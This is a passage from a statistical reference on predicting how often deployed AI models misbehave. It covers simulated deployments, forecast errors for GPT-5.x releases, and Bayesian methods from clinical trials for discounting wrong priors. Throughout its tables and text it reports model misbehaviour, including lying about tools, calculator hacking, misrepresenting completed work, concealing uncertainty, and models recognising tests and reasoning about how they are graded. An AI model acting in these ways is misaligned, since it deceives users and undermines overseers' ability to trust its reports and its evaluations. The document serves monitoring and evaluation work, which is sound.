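In the final results, the researchers' method did no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates. It did better than Challenging Prompts, but the researchers corrected an error in that baseline after seeing the outcomes, and they say the result no longer counts as confirmatory. The correction made the baseline stronger and therefore harder for their method to beat.

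That baseline was also fragile. To turn test scores into rates, the researchers fitted a straight line on the log scale for each kind of content, using data from only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the observed rate was 11.4. This category accounts for more than a third of the simulation's total advantage.

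### Why the previous model's rates were hard to beat

The table shows eight of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. All rates are per 100,000 turns. The last column is the simulation's score minus the score of a forecast that uses GPT-5.2's rate, also per 100,000 turns, so a positive number means the simulation did worse.

| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Difference in score |
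|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +99.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +57.0 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | +13.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | +7.6 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | −1.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | −6.0 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | −10.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −97.4 |
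| All 20 kinds | | | | +64.6 |

Nine of the 20 rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so assuming no change was bound to be nearly right for them. GPT-5.2's rates also came from real use, so they contained none of the errors that a simulated environment introduces. The simulation could do better only where the real change was larger than the simulation's own bias. Its forecast was almost exactly right for lying about tools, which became three times as common, but far too low for harassment, which rose by 13%.

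Among the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than GPT-5.2's rates for eight. Williams and colleagues present this as evidence that the simulation helps where help is most needed. But the comparison favours the simulation, because it includes only cases where a forecast of no change is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5, and nobody knows before release which cases these will be. Over all 20 kinds, the geometric mean error, calculated from the published figures, was a factor of 1.75 for the simulation and 1.80 for GPT-5.2's rates.

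The scoring rule gives more weight to common behaviours, so the overall score depends heavily on three kinds of misbehaviour: fabricated facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking. The forecast for extremism was wrong by a factor of 3.5 and the one for fabricated facts by 2.5, but the error for fabricated facts affected the score about 40 times as much (also a calculation). This weighting is reasonable for predicting the number of flagged replies, but the score doesn't measure how harmful each one is.

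One number could therefore change the result. The researchers had originally entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. With the wrong figure, the total in the table would have been about −156, which would have appeared to favour the simulation. With so few influential categories, the study could not detect a modest advantage for either method, so a p-value of 0.66 is weak evidence that they are equally good.

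A forecast of no change, however accurate on average, can never show a developer in advance that a new model will be worse, and it gives no rate for a behaviour that the previous model did not show. A developer would do better to use both sources when setting a prior, weighting each according to its past errors.

### Where the errors came from

The largest error was for calculator hacking. The forecast implied about 12 flagged replies in the 700,000 conversations, and the judge flagged about 246. The forecast was for the behaviour to become six times rarer than under GPT-5.2, but it became three times as common.

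Rerunning the simulation on GPT-5.4's own conversations splits the forecast error into two parts:

log(observed / forecast) = log(observed / second simulation) + log(second simulation / forecast)

The first part compares real and simulated replies in the same sort of conversations, so it measures faults in the simulated environment. The second compares two simulations that use conversations from different periods, so it measures the effect of changes in how people use the model. The two parts can have opposite signs and partly cancel each other out.

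Without the environment's faults, no forecast would have been wrong by a factor of more than about 2.5. These figures imply that the faults multiplied the error in the calculator hacking forecast by at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference, which they have since fixed, between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves real users.

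Developers cannot run this second simulation before release, but they can check the environment by simulating the current model and comparing the result with its real behaviour. For GPT-5.2, the simulated harassment rate was 37.6 and the observed rate was 56.0. Scaling the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same ratio raises it from 36.5 to 54, much closer to the observed 63.4. Applying the same adjustment to all nine kinds of content with published figures reduces the typical error only slightly, from a factor of 1.48 to 1.39 (again calculated from the published figures), and makes some forecasts worse.

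OpenAI has since published this kind of check in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which shows real and simulated rates for GPT-5.4 beside the forecasts for GPT-5.5. The card describes the method as experimental and its estimates as sometimes significantly biased.

Tools create a harder problem because their output depends on files, websites and other things that change. An unreleased model also cannot safely act on live systems. For coding agents, the researchers had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then asked GPT-5.4 to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, where 50% would mean it could not tell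 them apart. This is strong evidence that the simulations were realistic, although only one model judged them.

OpenAI still uses the method for coding agents. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many serious flags for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. A constant bias in the simulation would affect this comparison between models less than it would affect a forecast of an actual rate.

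### Rates that change while the model stays in use

A deployed model's rate of a given behaviour varies over time. Williams and colleagues calculated weekly rates for the three models before GPT-5.4 and compared the variation within each deployment with the change from one model to the next. At the median, rates varied more within a deployment than between successive models. The change of model mattered more only among the most variable kinds of misbehaviour.

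Some of the weekly variation must be chance. The GPT-5.2 sample averages about 27,000 conversations a week, so a behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would produce only two or three flagged replies each week. OpenAI also adjusted its models during deployment, for example by changing their standing instructions, so not all of the rest of the variation came from users.

The gamma-Poisson update, which combines a forecast with later counts, understates the uncertainty if the rate changes from week to week. A forecast could be right for the first two weeks and wrong two months later. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period to get more variety, but they now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

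### Whether the model could tell that it was in a test

A forecast will also be wrong if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues examined this with GPT-5.2 by asking it to classify conversations as real use or tests. They also searched its reasoning for statements that it was in a safety test and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how others oversee or grade it.

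| Measure | Real use | Simulated deployment | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations classified as tests | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning that mentions being in a safety test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% and 26.8% in two groups of safety tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8% to 76% |

Simulated conversations were far closer to real ones than conventional tests were. The contrast on the first measure is partly due to the choice of tests, many of which were exam questions or coding tasks with an obvious format. The evidence for the forecasts is the similarity between the first two columns.

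All three figures are slightly lower in the simulation than in real use. A reply in the forum discussion of Williams and colleagues' paper suggests that tool errors and other unexpected events make models suspect they are being tested, and that such events are more common in real use. The last two measures only detect awareness of being tested that a model expresses in its written reasoning.

### Forecasts from public conversations

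Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public dataset of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply for 100,000 of them. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a given behaviour, they were right 64% of the time, which is better than chance but too weak to decide between two similar models.

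*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. Rates in WildChat had a correlation of 0.65 with rates in real use, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11. An auditor could use such a forecast to separate common behaviours from rare ones, but should give it little weight as a prior. WildChat did reveal calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to that in real use, even though the original conversations came from models that did not have this fault.

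Outside auditors usually can't see a model's reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the judge, the average error for deceptive and related behaviours rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. This makes sense, since a judge can hardly tell that a model is hiding its doubts without seeing its reasoning.

WildChat was least useful for behaviours involving tools and longer tasks, which are rare in its short conversations. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for these six behaviours than for the rest. The exact size of that gap is doubtful because it is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for a group of eight behaviours that includes all six. They also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, and the order closely matched an earlier ranking from Petri, Anthropic's automated testing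 tool. But they could not check the rates behind their ranking without usage data from the other companies.

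## A worked example: pooling forecast errors across kinds of misbehaviour

A developer who has forecast several earlier releases can check how wrong those forecasts were. If the errors are exchangeable, the developer can use them to estimate how wrong the next forecast is likely to be, and so turn a single forecast number into a prior. The example below is this reference's own calculation from the rates that Williams and colleagues published. It applies the typical error from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to the forecast for GPT-5.4.

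### The errors in 18 earlier forecasts

The forecast error is the natural logarithm of the observed rate divided by the forecast rate. An error of 0 means the forecast was exact, +0.69 means the behaviour was twice as common as forecast, and −0.69 means it was half as common. Because the error depends only on the ratio of the two rates, errors for rare and common behaviours can be pooled in one distribution. All rates are per 100,000 turns.

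| Kind of content | GPT-5.1 forecast | GPT-5.1 observed | Error | GPT-5.2 forecast | GPT-5.2 observed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 1.3 | 2.0 | +0.43 | 1.3 | 0.8 | −0.49 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 4.6 | 9.4 | +0.71 | 9.9 | 7.2 | −0.32 |
| Hate | 20.2 | 38.0 | +0.63 | 27.6 | 17.8 | −0.44 |
| Harassment | 38.6 | 70.4 | +0.60 | 29.2 | 56.0 | +0.65 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 14.3 | 19.7 | +0.32 | 6.2 | 24.9 | +1.39 |
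| Violence | 10.5 | 11.3 | +0.07 | 5.6 | 11.4 | +0.71 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 21.3 | 23.6 | +0.10 | 22.3 | 13.2 | −0.52 |
| Other sexual content | 65.0 | 53.0 | −0.20 | 37.8 | 88.7 | +0.85 |
| Self-harm | 6.2 | 5.5 | −0.12 | 1.3 | 5.0 | +1.35 |

The mean of the 18 errors is 0.32, so the observed rates were typically about 1.4 times the forecasts. Their standard deviation is 0.59, which corresponds to a factor of 1.8 in either direction.

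Part of that spread is counting noise. The logarithm of a count has a variance of roughly 1 divided by the count, so the noise is largest where events are rare. For GPT-5.2's extremism rate, one more or one fewer flagged reply would change the error by at least 0.4. Averaged over the 18 pairs, noise in the observed counts has a variance of about 0.08, and extremism accounts for 60% of it. Subtracting 0.08 from the total variance of 0.35 leaves 0.27, or a spread of 0.52. The simulated counts are noisy too, but that noise should stay in the spread because the next forecast will also contain it.

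The rest of the example uses 0.59, the wider value, because it is safer and the correction is small compared with the uncertainty. Eighteen errors give only a rough estimate of the spread, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.89 even if the errors are independent.

### What a forecast is worth

If forecast errors follow a normal distribution with this mean and spread, each GPT-5.4 forecast implies a prior for the true rate. The prior's median is 1.4 times the forecast, and its 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 4.4 times the forecast. The forecast for hate was 25.1 per 100,000 turns, so the interval is about 11 to 111 per 100,000.

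To update this prior with the simple formula for counts, an analyst can replace it with a gamma distribution that has the same mean and standard deviation. With a spread of σ on the log scale, the gamma distribution's weight in events is

a = 1 / (e^(σ²) − 1),

which gives 2.4 for σ = 0.59. The prior mean is 1.64 times the forecast. It is higher than the median because a rate can exceed the forecast by much more than it can fall short of it.

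Other definitions of prior weight give slightly different numbers. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (2019) warns that similar methods can give surprisingly different results when the prior and the data do not have matching mathematical forms. *Bayesian leveraging of historical control data for a clinical trial* (2019) compares the information in a prior with the information in one observed event, which gives 1/σ², or 2.8 events, for the logarithm of a rate. Using the spread of 0.52 in the gamma formula gives 3.2. By any of these calculations, a forecast carries as much weight as two to three events, or slightly more.

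This weight does not depend on the forecast rate, but the amount of traffic needed to match it does.

| True rate | Turns after which the data outweigh the forecast |
|---|---|
| 250 per 100,000 turns | about 1,000 |
| 25 per 100,000 turns | about 10,000 |
| 1 per 100,000 turns | about 240,000 |
| 1 per 10 million turns | about 24 million |

For common misbehaviour, the forecast is mainly useful before release, since a busy service produces 10,000 turns almost immediately. For very rare misbehaviour, the forecast can influence the estimate for months if people or judges check only a sample of the traffic. But a simulation of this size cannot produce such a forecast, because OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The spread of past errors also comes from behaviours with rates of about 1 to 90 per 100,000, and these data do not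 show that it applies to rates thousands of times lower.

The number of simulated replies is a very misleading guide to how much weight a forecast deserves. If roughly 200,000 conversations were simulated, the hate forecast for GPT-5.4 rests on about 50 flagged replies. Treating those as 50 real events would give the prior about 20 times too much weight. Simulating more conversations would barely improve this forecast, because most of the error for a behaviour this common comes from differences between the simulation and real use. It would help for extremism, where the forecast rests on two or three flagged replies.

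### Updating two forecasts with early data

Suppose a monitoring team checks GPT-5.4's first 20,000 turns. Williams and colleagues do not report counts for a sample this small, so the counts below are invented, but they are plausible given the final rates. "Without pooling" is the raw rate in the small sample, and "with pooling" is the posterior mean under the prior from the 18 earlier errors. Rates are per 100,000 turns.

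| Kind of content | Forecast | Events in first 20,000 turns | Without pooling | With pooling | Final published rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 25.1 | 4 | 20 | 25 | 39.0 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 8 | 40 | 40 | 39.0 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 12 | 60 | 56 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 1 | 5 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 2 | 10 | 3.3 | 4.6 |

For hate, the prior is equivalent to about 5,700 turns and has 22% of the weight, so pooling only slightly reduces the effect of an unlucky count. For extremism, the prior is equivalent to about 110,000 turns and has 85% of the weight. A single extremism event raises the raw rate from 0 to 5 but the pooled estimate only from 1.8 to 2.6.

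If we treat the final rates as the true ones and average over all the counts that chance might produce, pooling reduces the root-mean-square error from 14 to 11 for hate and from 4.8 to 2.2 for extremism. The pooled extremism estimates are still too low in every row, because the forecast was too low by more than the usual factor and 20,000 turns are too few to correct it. With the full 700,000 conversations, the prior's weight falls to 14% for extremism and below 1% for hate.

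Pooling makes an estimate less accurate when the forecast is badly wrong. Calculator hacking was forecast at 1.7 per 100,000 turns, but its final rate was 35.2. At that rate, about seven events would appear in the first 20,000 turns. The raw rate would be 35, but the pooled estimate would be only 9. A team that looked only at the pooled estimate would underestimate the rate by a factor of about four.

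The same prior also gives a probability of only about 1 in 10,000 to seven or more events in that sample, which shows that something is wrong. Williams and colleagues sampled about 50,000 conversations a day, so at their pace the warning could have come within a day. Monitors should therefore report how unlikely each count was under the prior, alongside the updated rate. Once a forecast has failed this badly, the analyst should give it less weight, and clinical trials offer several methods for doing so.

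### Ranking all 20 kinds of misbehaviour

The next table ranks the GPT-5.4 forecasts by how far each error is from the mean of 0.32, in units of the spread. A positive distance means the behaviour was more common than the forecast implied, after allowing for the usual underestimate.

| Kind of misbehaviour | Forecast | Observed | Observed divided by forecast | Distance from mean error, in spreads |
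|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 20.7 | +4.6 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 | +1.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | +1.3 |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 0.7 | −1.2 |
| False claims of background work | 12.1 | 8.3 | 0.7 | −1.2 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 339.0 | 246.8 | 0.7 | −1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | +1.0 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 22.6 | 17.6 | 0.8 | −1.0 |
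| Stated awareness of being tested | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0.8 | −0.9 |
| Claims of real-world experiences | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2 | +0.8 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 281.2 | 259.1 | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 12.0 | 11.4 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | +0.4 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.7 | +0.3 |
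| Violence | 11.5 | 13.7 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Other sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.9 | 12.3 | 1.6 | +0.2 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | +0.2 |

Apart from calculator hacking, the prior fits well. Thirteen of the 20 errors are within one spread of the mean and 19 are within two, compared with about 14 and 19 expected under a normal distribution. Hate comes last even though its observed rate was 1.6 times the forecast, because an underestimate of that size is typical for this method.

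If the mean and spread were known exactly, an error as large as the one for calculator hacking would have a 1-in-400,000 chance of occurring. Both were estimated from only 18 errors, which raises the probability to about 1 in 5,000. The calculator hacking forecast also rested on only three or so simulated events, but the error is still 3.4 spreads from the mean after adding all of that counting noise to the spread. Even across 20 categories, one such error is very unlikely to be chance.

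Ranking raw errors can mislead, as ranking raw rates did with the toxoplasmosis data. *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (2025) finds that shrinking estimates toward their mean helps most when each keeps only a small share of its deviation from that mean. After 20,000 turns, an extremism error based on one event would keep about a quarter of its deviation, so an analyst should shrink the errors before ranking such an early sample. In the full sample, the calculator hacking error is based on about 246 flagged replies and keeps 99% of its deviation, so it would still rank first after shrinkage.

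The table ranks results by how surprising they were, not by how harmful. Compared with calculator hacking, fabricated facts were about nine times as common and sexual content involving minors is far more serious, but neither result was very surprising. A team that investigated only the top of the table would miss a serious problem that the forecast had correctly predicted.

### Does deception belong in the same pool?

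All 18 earlier errors concern disallowed content, but nine of the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts concern deception and related behaviour. Pooling them assumes that errors in predicting hate speech are informative about errors in predicting false claims about tools, and the GPT-5.4 results make it possible to check this.

| Errors | Number | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, disallowed content | 18 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
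| GPT-5.4, disallowed content | 11 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4, deception and related behaviour | 9 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| The same without calculator hacking | 8 | 0.07 | 0.51 |

The distribution fits the new model's disallowed content well, including two kinds that were not among the earlier 18 pairs. For deception, the spread fits eight of the nine kinds, but the mean does not. Those eight forecasts were about right on average, so multiplying them by 1.4 would have biased them upward. Applying the correction to every forecast reduces the typical error for disallowed content from a factor of 1.6 to 1.5, but increases it for deception and related behaviour from 2.0 to 2.2. These changes nearly cancel, so neither would show in an average over all 20 kinds.

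It is harder to decide whether behaviour involving tools needs a wider spread. Sheahan and Carroll forecast six kinds of misbehaviour poorly from public conversations: misrepresenting completed work, false claims of background work, fabricated facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealed uncertainty. With OpenAI's recent private conversations, five of the six have ordinary errors, and only calculator hacking has an unusually large one. With a spread of 1.10, a forecast would be worth less than one event, and calculator hacking would be only 2.4 spreads from the mean for its class. But this is partly circular, because calculator hacking is what makes that spread so wide.

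A reasonable compromise would be to estimate separate means for disallowed content and deception, and to use a distribution with heavier tails than the normal, which allows for one very large error without making every forecast nearly worthless. The developer should also record the cause of each large error. If the software difference that Williams and colleagues have since fixed did cause most of the calculator hacking error, the next forecast for that behaviour should be much better, and the developer should give the old error less weight.

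### Errors that a release shares

The calculation so far treats each error as independent, but a fault in the simulation or a change in who uses the model can affect many forecasts at once. Election forecasters face a similar problem. *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (2025) explains that polls in one election can share a bias, for instance because every pollster has trouble reaching the same groups of voters. Averaging more polls from that election often cannot remove this bias. Similarly, tracking more kinds of misbehaviour cannot remove an error that affects the whole release.

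Ten of the 11 forecasts that OpenAI published for GPT-5.4 on release day were lower than the observed rates, typically by a factor of 1.8. The improved simulation in April raised eight of the 11 forecasts and reduced that factor to 1.5. The ten underestimates partly had a common source, so it would be a mistake to count them as ten separate pieces of evidence about the method.

A model can include this by splitting each error into three parts:

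forecast error = long-run mean + release effect + remainder

The release effect is the same for every kind of misbehaviour in one release. It lets the common kinds, which accumulate events quickly, improve the estimates for the rare ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that release effects have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the remainders 0.5. In the first days, six common kinds turn out on average twice as frequent as their priors implied, with little counting noise. The share of this deviation that the model attributes to the release is

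0.3² / (0.3² + 0.5²/6) = 68%.

The expected rate of every other kind then rises by a factor of 2^0.68, or about 1.6. A team would raise its estimate for extremism before seeing any extremist content. In the simpler model, which has no release effect, data on the six common kinds would not change that estimate.

The published data can't show how large release effects are. For the nine kinds of content with forecasts for all three models, the average errors were 0.28, 0.35 and 0.29. These averages differ by less than independent errors usually would, so there is no sign of a release effect on the mean, but three releases are too few to rule one out. The averages are consistently positive, which suggests a lasting bias in the simulation that a developer can correct.

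The releases differ more in spread, which is 0.34 for GPT-5.1 and 0.80 for GPT-5.2. Some of the difference is counting noise, especially for extremism and self-harm. Used alone, the GPT-5.1 spread would give a new forecast the weight of about eight events, and the GPT-5.2 spread would give it the weight of about one. A developer using this method should therefore repeat the calculation with several weights before deciding how much evidence would justify an investigation.

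## When the expectation is wrong: methods from clinical trials

OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of about 20. Medical statisticians have long had to plan for errors of this kind, because clinical trials often reuse results from earlier patients. A new trial that reuses placebo results from earlier trials needs fewer placebo patients of its own, but if the new patients respond differently, the old results bias the conclusion. Researchers have developed tests for this mismatch, called prior-data conflict, and priors that count for less when it occurs.

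### How an ordinary prior hides a conflict

Suppose a developer forecasts 2 events per 100,000 turns and gives that forecast the same weight as observing 20 events in a million turns. Monitors then check a million turns and find 60 events, or 6 per 100,000. The gamma update adds the event counts and the turn counts, so the posterior is equivalent to observing 80 events in 2 million turns. Its mean is 4.0 per 100,000, with a 95% interval of 3.2 to 4.9.

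Neither source supports a rate of 4, since the prior's interval was 1.2 to 3.0 and the new data alone give 4.6 to 7.6. The forecast and the data differ threefold, but the update uses only the totals, so the estimate and its interval would have been the same if both sources had given a rate of 4, with 40 events each. Normal distributions have the same defect, because the posterior variance, 1/(1/v₁ + 1/v₂), does not depend on the distance between the two means.

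More data would correct the estimate, but slowly. If the true rate were 6, the posterior mean would still be only 5.6 after 10 million turns.

The US drug regulator's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (FDA, 2026), describes the same danger in trials on children. If a company gave its adult results full weight, they would often meet the usual standard of success before any child had enrolled, and would then outweigh the results of the children's trial. The guidance says a prior centred on a similar benefit but with a wider spread is often preferable.

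### Testing for conflict

The probabilities that a prior implies for the possible counts form its prior predictive distribution:

m(y) = ∫ f(y | λ) π(λ) dλ

Here π(λ) is the prior and f(y | λ) is the probability of y events if the rate is λ. For a gamma prior worth *a* events in *b* units of use, and *n* new units, the integral is

m(y) = [Γ(a + y) / (Γ(a) × y!)] × (b/(b + n))^a × (n/(b + n))^y,

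where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

In 1980 the statistician George Box proposed checking a model by adding up the probabilities of all outcomes no more probable than the observed one. A small total means the observation was surprising. A monitoring team worried about too much misbehaviour can add up only the probabilities of the observed count and any higher count.

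In the example above, the prior predictive distribution has a mean of 20 events and a standard deviation of 6.3. A count of 32 or more has a probability of about 5%, and a count of 60 or more about 2 in a million. This check clearly shows a problem that the ordinary update does not reveal.

Michael Evans and Hadas Moshonov refined the check in 2006 by applying it to a summary that contains all the information about the unknown rate, such as the total count. If all 60 events came on one day, that would be evidence against a constant rate, an assumption the analyst should test separately. The FDA takes its formal definition of prior-data conflict from their paper.

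The check has two weaknesses. With a very vague prior, almost no count is surprising, so a forecast can pass because it predicted so little. The check may also miss a large conflict when the sample is small, as a trial of the drug secukinumab illustrates.

### The secukinumab trial

In 2013, Dominique Baeten and colleagues published a trial of secukinumab for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. They supplemented the trial's placebo group with the placebo groups of eight earlier trials. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (Ohigashi, Murasaki and Gosho, 2026) gives the counts and reanalyses them. In the earlier trials, 127 of 513 placebo patients (25%) had improved by the standard measure. In the 2013 trial, 14 of 23 patients improved on secukinumab and one of six on placebo.

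The 513 earlier patients are worth far fewer than 513 new ones, because the placebo response differed between trials, from 12% (9 of 78) to 37% (19 of 51). Some of this variation is chance. Removing it leaves a between-trial spread of about 0.28 in log odds, or 5 percentage points near a rate of 25% (calculated for this reference from the published counts). The variance of the prior for a new trial's log odds is then the square of that spread, 0.078, plus 0.022 for uncertainty about the average. One patient provides information of p(1 − p), or 0.189 at this response rate, so the prior is worth

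1 / (0.100 × 0.189) = 53 patients.

Even an unlimited number of earlier trials would provide only as much information as about 68 patients, because they would remove the uncertainty about the average but not the differences between trials. Menssen, Kneuer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* that complete pooling understates the real variability because it ignores those differences.

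The borrowed data still make the estimate much more precise. With the six new placebo patients alone, the 95% interval for the response rate is about 4% to 58%. A prior worth 53 patients narrows it to roughly 14% to 36%.

The weight given to earlier trials also depends on the method. Ohigashi and colleagues applied eight borrowing methods and measured how many extra placebo patients the earlier trials counted as in each analysis, which ranged from 27 to 269. The highest number came from a method that treats each earlier trial as either fully compatible with the new one or irrelevant. All eight analyses showed a benefit of secukinumab, with broadly similar intervals, so the choice of method hardly affected the conclusion, though the large difference between 61% and 17% made this an easy case.

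The new placebo group did not conflict with the prior, which predicted about 1.5 responses among six patients; one occurred. Four or more responses would have been surprising, because their probability under the 53-patient prior was about 5%. But if the true placebo response rate had been 50%, twice the expected rate, only 34% of such trials would have had four or more responses. Similarly, if a monitoring team has checked very little of a system's use, finding no conflict is weak evidence that the forecast was right.

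### Three ways to discount a prior

A **power prior** raises the likelihood of the earlier data to a power γ between 0 and 1:

π(λ) ∝ π₀(λ) × L(λ | earlier data)^γ

Here π₀ is a vague starting prior and L is the likelihood. For counts, the earlier data have the weight of γ × a events in γ × b units of use. They count in full at γ = 1 and not at all at γ = 0.

If the analyst fixes γ in advance, the discount is the same however well the new data match the old. For calculator hacking, the ordinary update after seven events in 20,000 turns gave an estimate of 9 per 100,000. With γ = 0.5 the estimate is 13, and with γ = 0.1 it is 25. Using γ = 0.1 for every forecast would correct this error but discard most of the information in the good forecasts.

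An analyst can also put a prior on γ and estimate it from the data, but this takes more data than one might expect. In the secukinumab reanalysis, Ohigashi and colleagues gave each of the eight earlier trials its own γ. All eight estimates stayed close to the prior's centre of 0.5, because the six new placebo patients provided little information about which earlier trials were relevant.

A **commensurate prior** treats the difference between old and new as an unknown quantity:

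log(current rate) = log(earlier rate) + β, where β ~ Normal(0, s²)

If the earlier estimate has variance v on the log scale, the prior for the current rate has variance v + s², so a larger s means less borrowing from the earlier data. The analyst also puts a prior on s, so a large gap between the old and new data makes large values of s more plausible and reduces the earlier data's weight.

The prior built from OpenAI's 18 earlier errors has much the same form, but it fixes the average of β at 0.32 and its spread at 0.59, so it can't adjust when one forecast fails badly. With many forecasts, an analyst can use the horseshoe prior described by Ohigashi and colleagues, which pulls most differences strongly towards zero but lets a few remain large. This would suit the GPT-5.4 results, where 19 errors were ordinary and one was enormous.

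A **robust mixture prior** combines an informative part, based on the earlier data, with a vague part that largely ignores them:

π(λ) = w × π_inf(λ) + (1 − w) × π_vag(λ)

In 2014, Heinz Schmidli and colleagues proposed this form for borrowing from several earlier trials. The weight w is the prior probability that the earlier data are relevant.

Bayes' rule shows how the weight changes. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood f(y | λ) gives

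w × π_inf(λ) f(y | λ) + (1 − w) × π_vag(λ) f(y | λ).

Each product of a prior and the likelihood equals that part's own posterior multiplied by m(y), the probability it gave to the observed count. The combined posterior is therefore a mixture of the two separate posteriors, and the informative part's new weight is

w′ = w × m_inf(y) / [w × m_inf(y) + (1 − w) × m_vag(y)].

This is simpler in terms of odds:

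w′/(1 − w′) = w/(1 − w) × m_inf(y)/m_vag(y)

The forecast gains weight if it predicted the observed count better than the vague part did, and loses weight if it did worse. The update compares the two prior predictive probabilities of that count, while the test for conflict checks whether one such probability is small.

### The mixture applied to calculator hacking

The informative part here is the gamma prior for calculator hacking, which has a mean of 2.8 per 100,000 turns and the weight of 2.4 events, and predicts an average of 0.6 events in 20,000 turns. The vague part is a gamma distribution with a mean of 100 per 100,000 turns and the weight of one event. That mean is a round number near 88, the average GPT-5.2 rate for the eight kinds of misbehaviour compared earlier.

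The starting weight of the informative part is set by judgement at 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. None of the 18 earlier forecasts failed on this scale, but that is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 15%.

Monitors then find seven events, an invented count that matches the final rate. The informative part gave this count a probability of 0.000078, and the vague part gave it 0.034. The new odds are

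9 × 0.000078 / 0.034 = 0.021,

so the informative part's weight falls from 0.9 to 0.02. The estimated rate is 37.5 per 100,000 turns, with a 95% interval of roughly 13 to 70. The ordinary update gives 9, with an interval of about 4 to 15, which excludes the final published rate of 35.2.

The starting weight matters little here. A starting weight of 0.5 would have given a final weight of 0.002, and a starting weight of 0.99 would have given 0.19.

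The mixture also does little harm when the forecast is adequate. The weight on its informative part would rise to at least 0.98 after zero or one event, and would be 0.95 after two events, 0.59 after four and 0.26 after five.

A count of four is awkward because it leaves both parts plausible. The informative part gives an estimate of about 6 and the vague part about 24, so the overall mean of 13 lies in a gap between them. Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* that a posterior with two separate peaks is a sign of unresolved conflict. An analyst should then report both estimates and collect more data.

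### The width of the vague part

The most serious objection to mixture priors is that the result depends on how the analyst sets the vague part. Weru and colleagues tested this for trials with normally distributed outcomes and found that the vague part's width, centre, shape and starting weight all strongly affected the error rates. They recommend considering these choices together.

The calculator hacking example shows how large the effect can be. The next table varies only the mean of the vague part, which also determines its width. Rates are per 100,000 turns.

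| Mean of the vague part | Informative part's weight after seven events | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 0.59 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 26.0 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 35.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.59 | 21.8 |
| 100,000 | 0.93 | 10.9 |

If the vague part has the same mean as the forecast, it also makes seven events very improbable, so the forecast keeps most of its weight. An extremely wide vague part also fails, because it spreads its probability over rates that would produce hundreds or thousands of events and leaves very little for a count of seven. In the last row, the forecast's weight rises above its starting value of 0.9, although the forecast was badly wrong.

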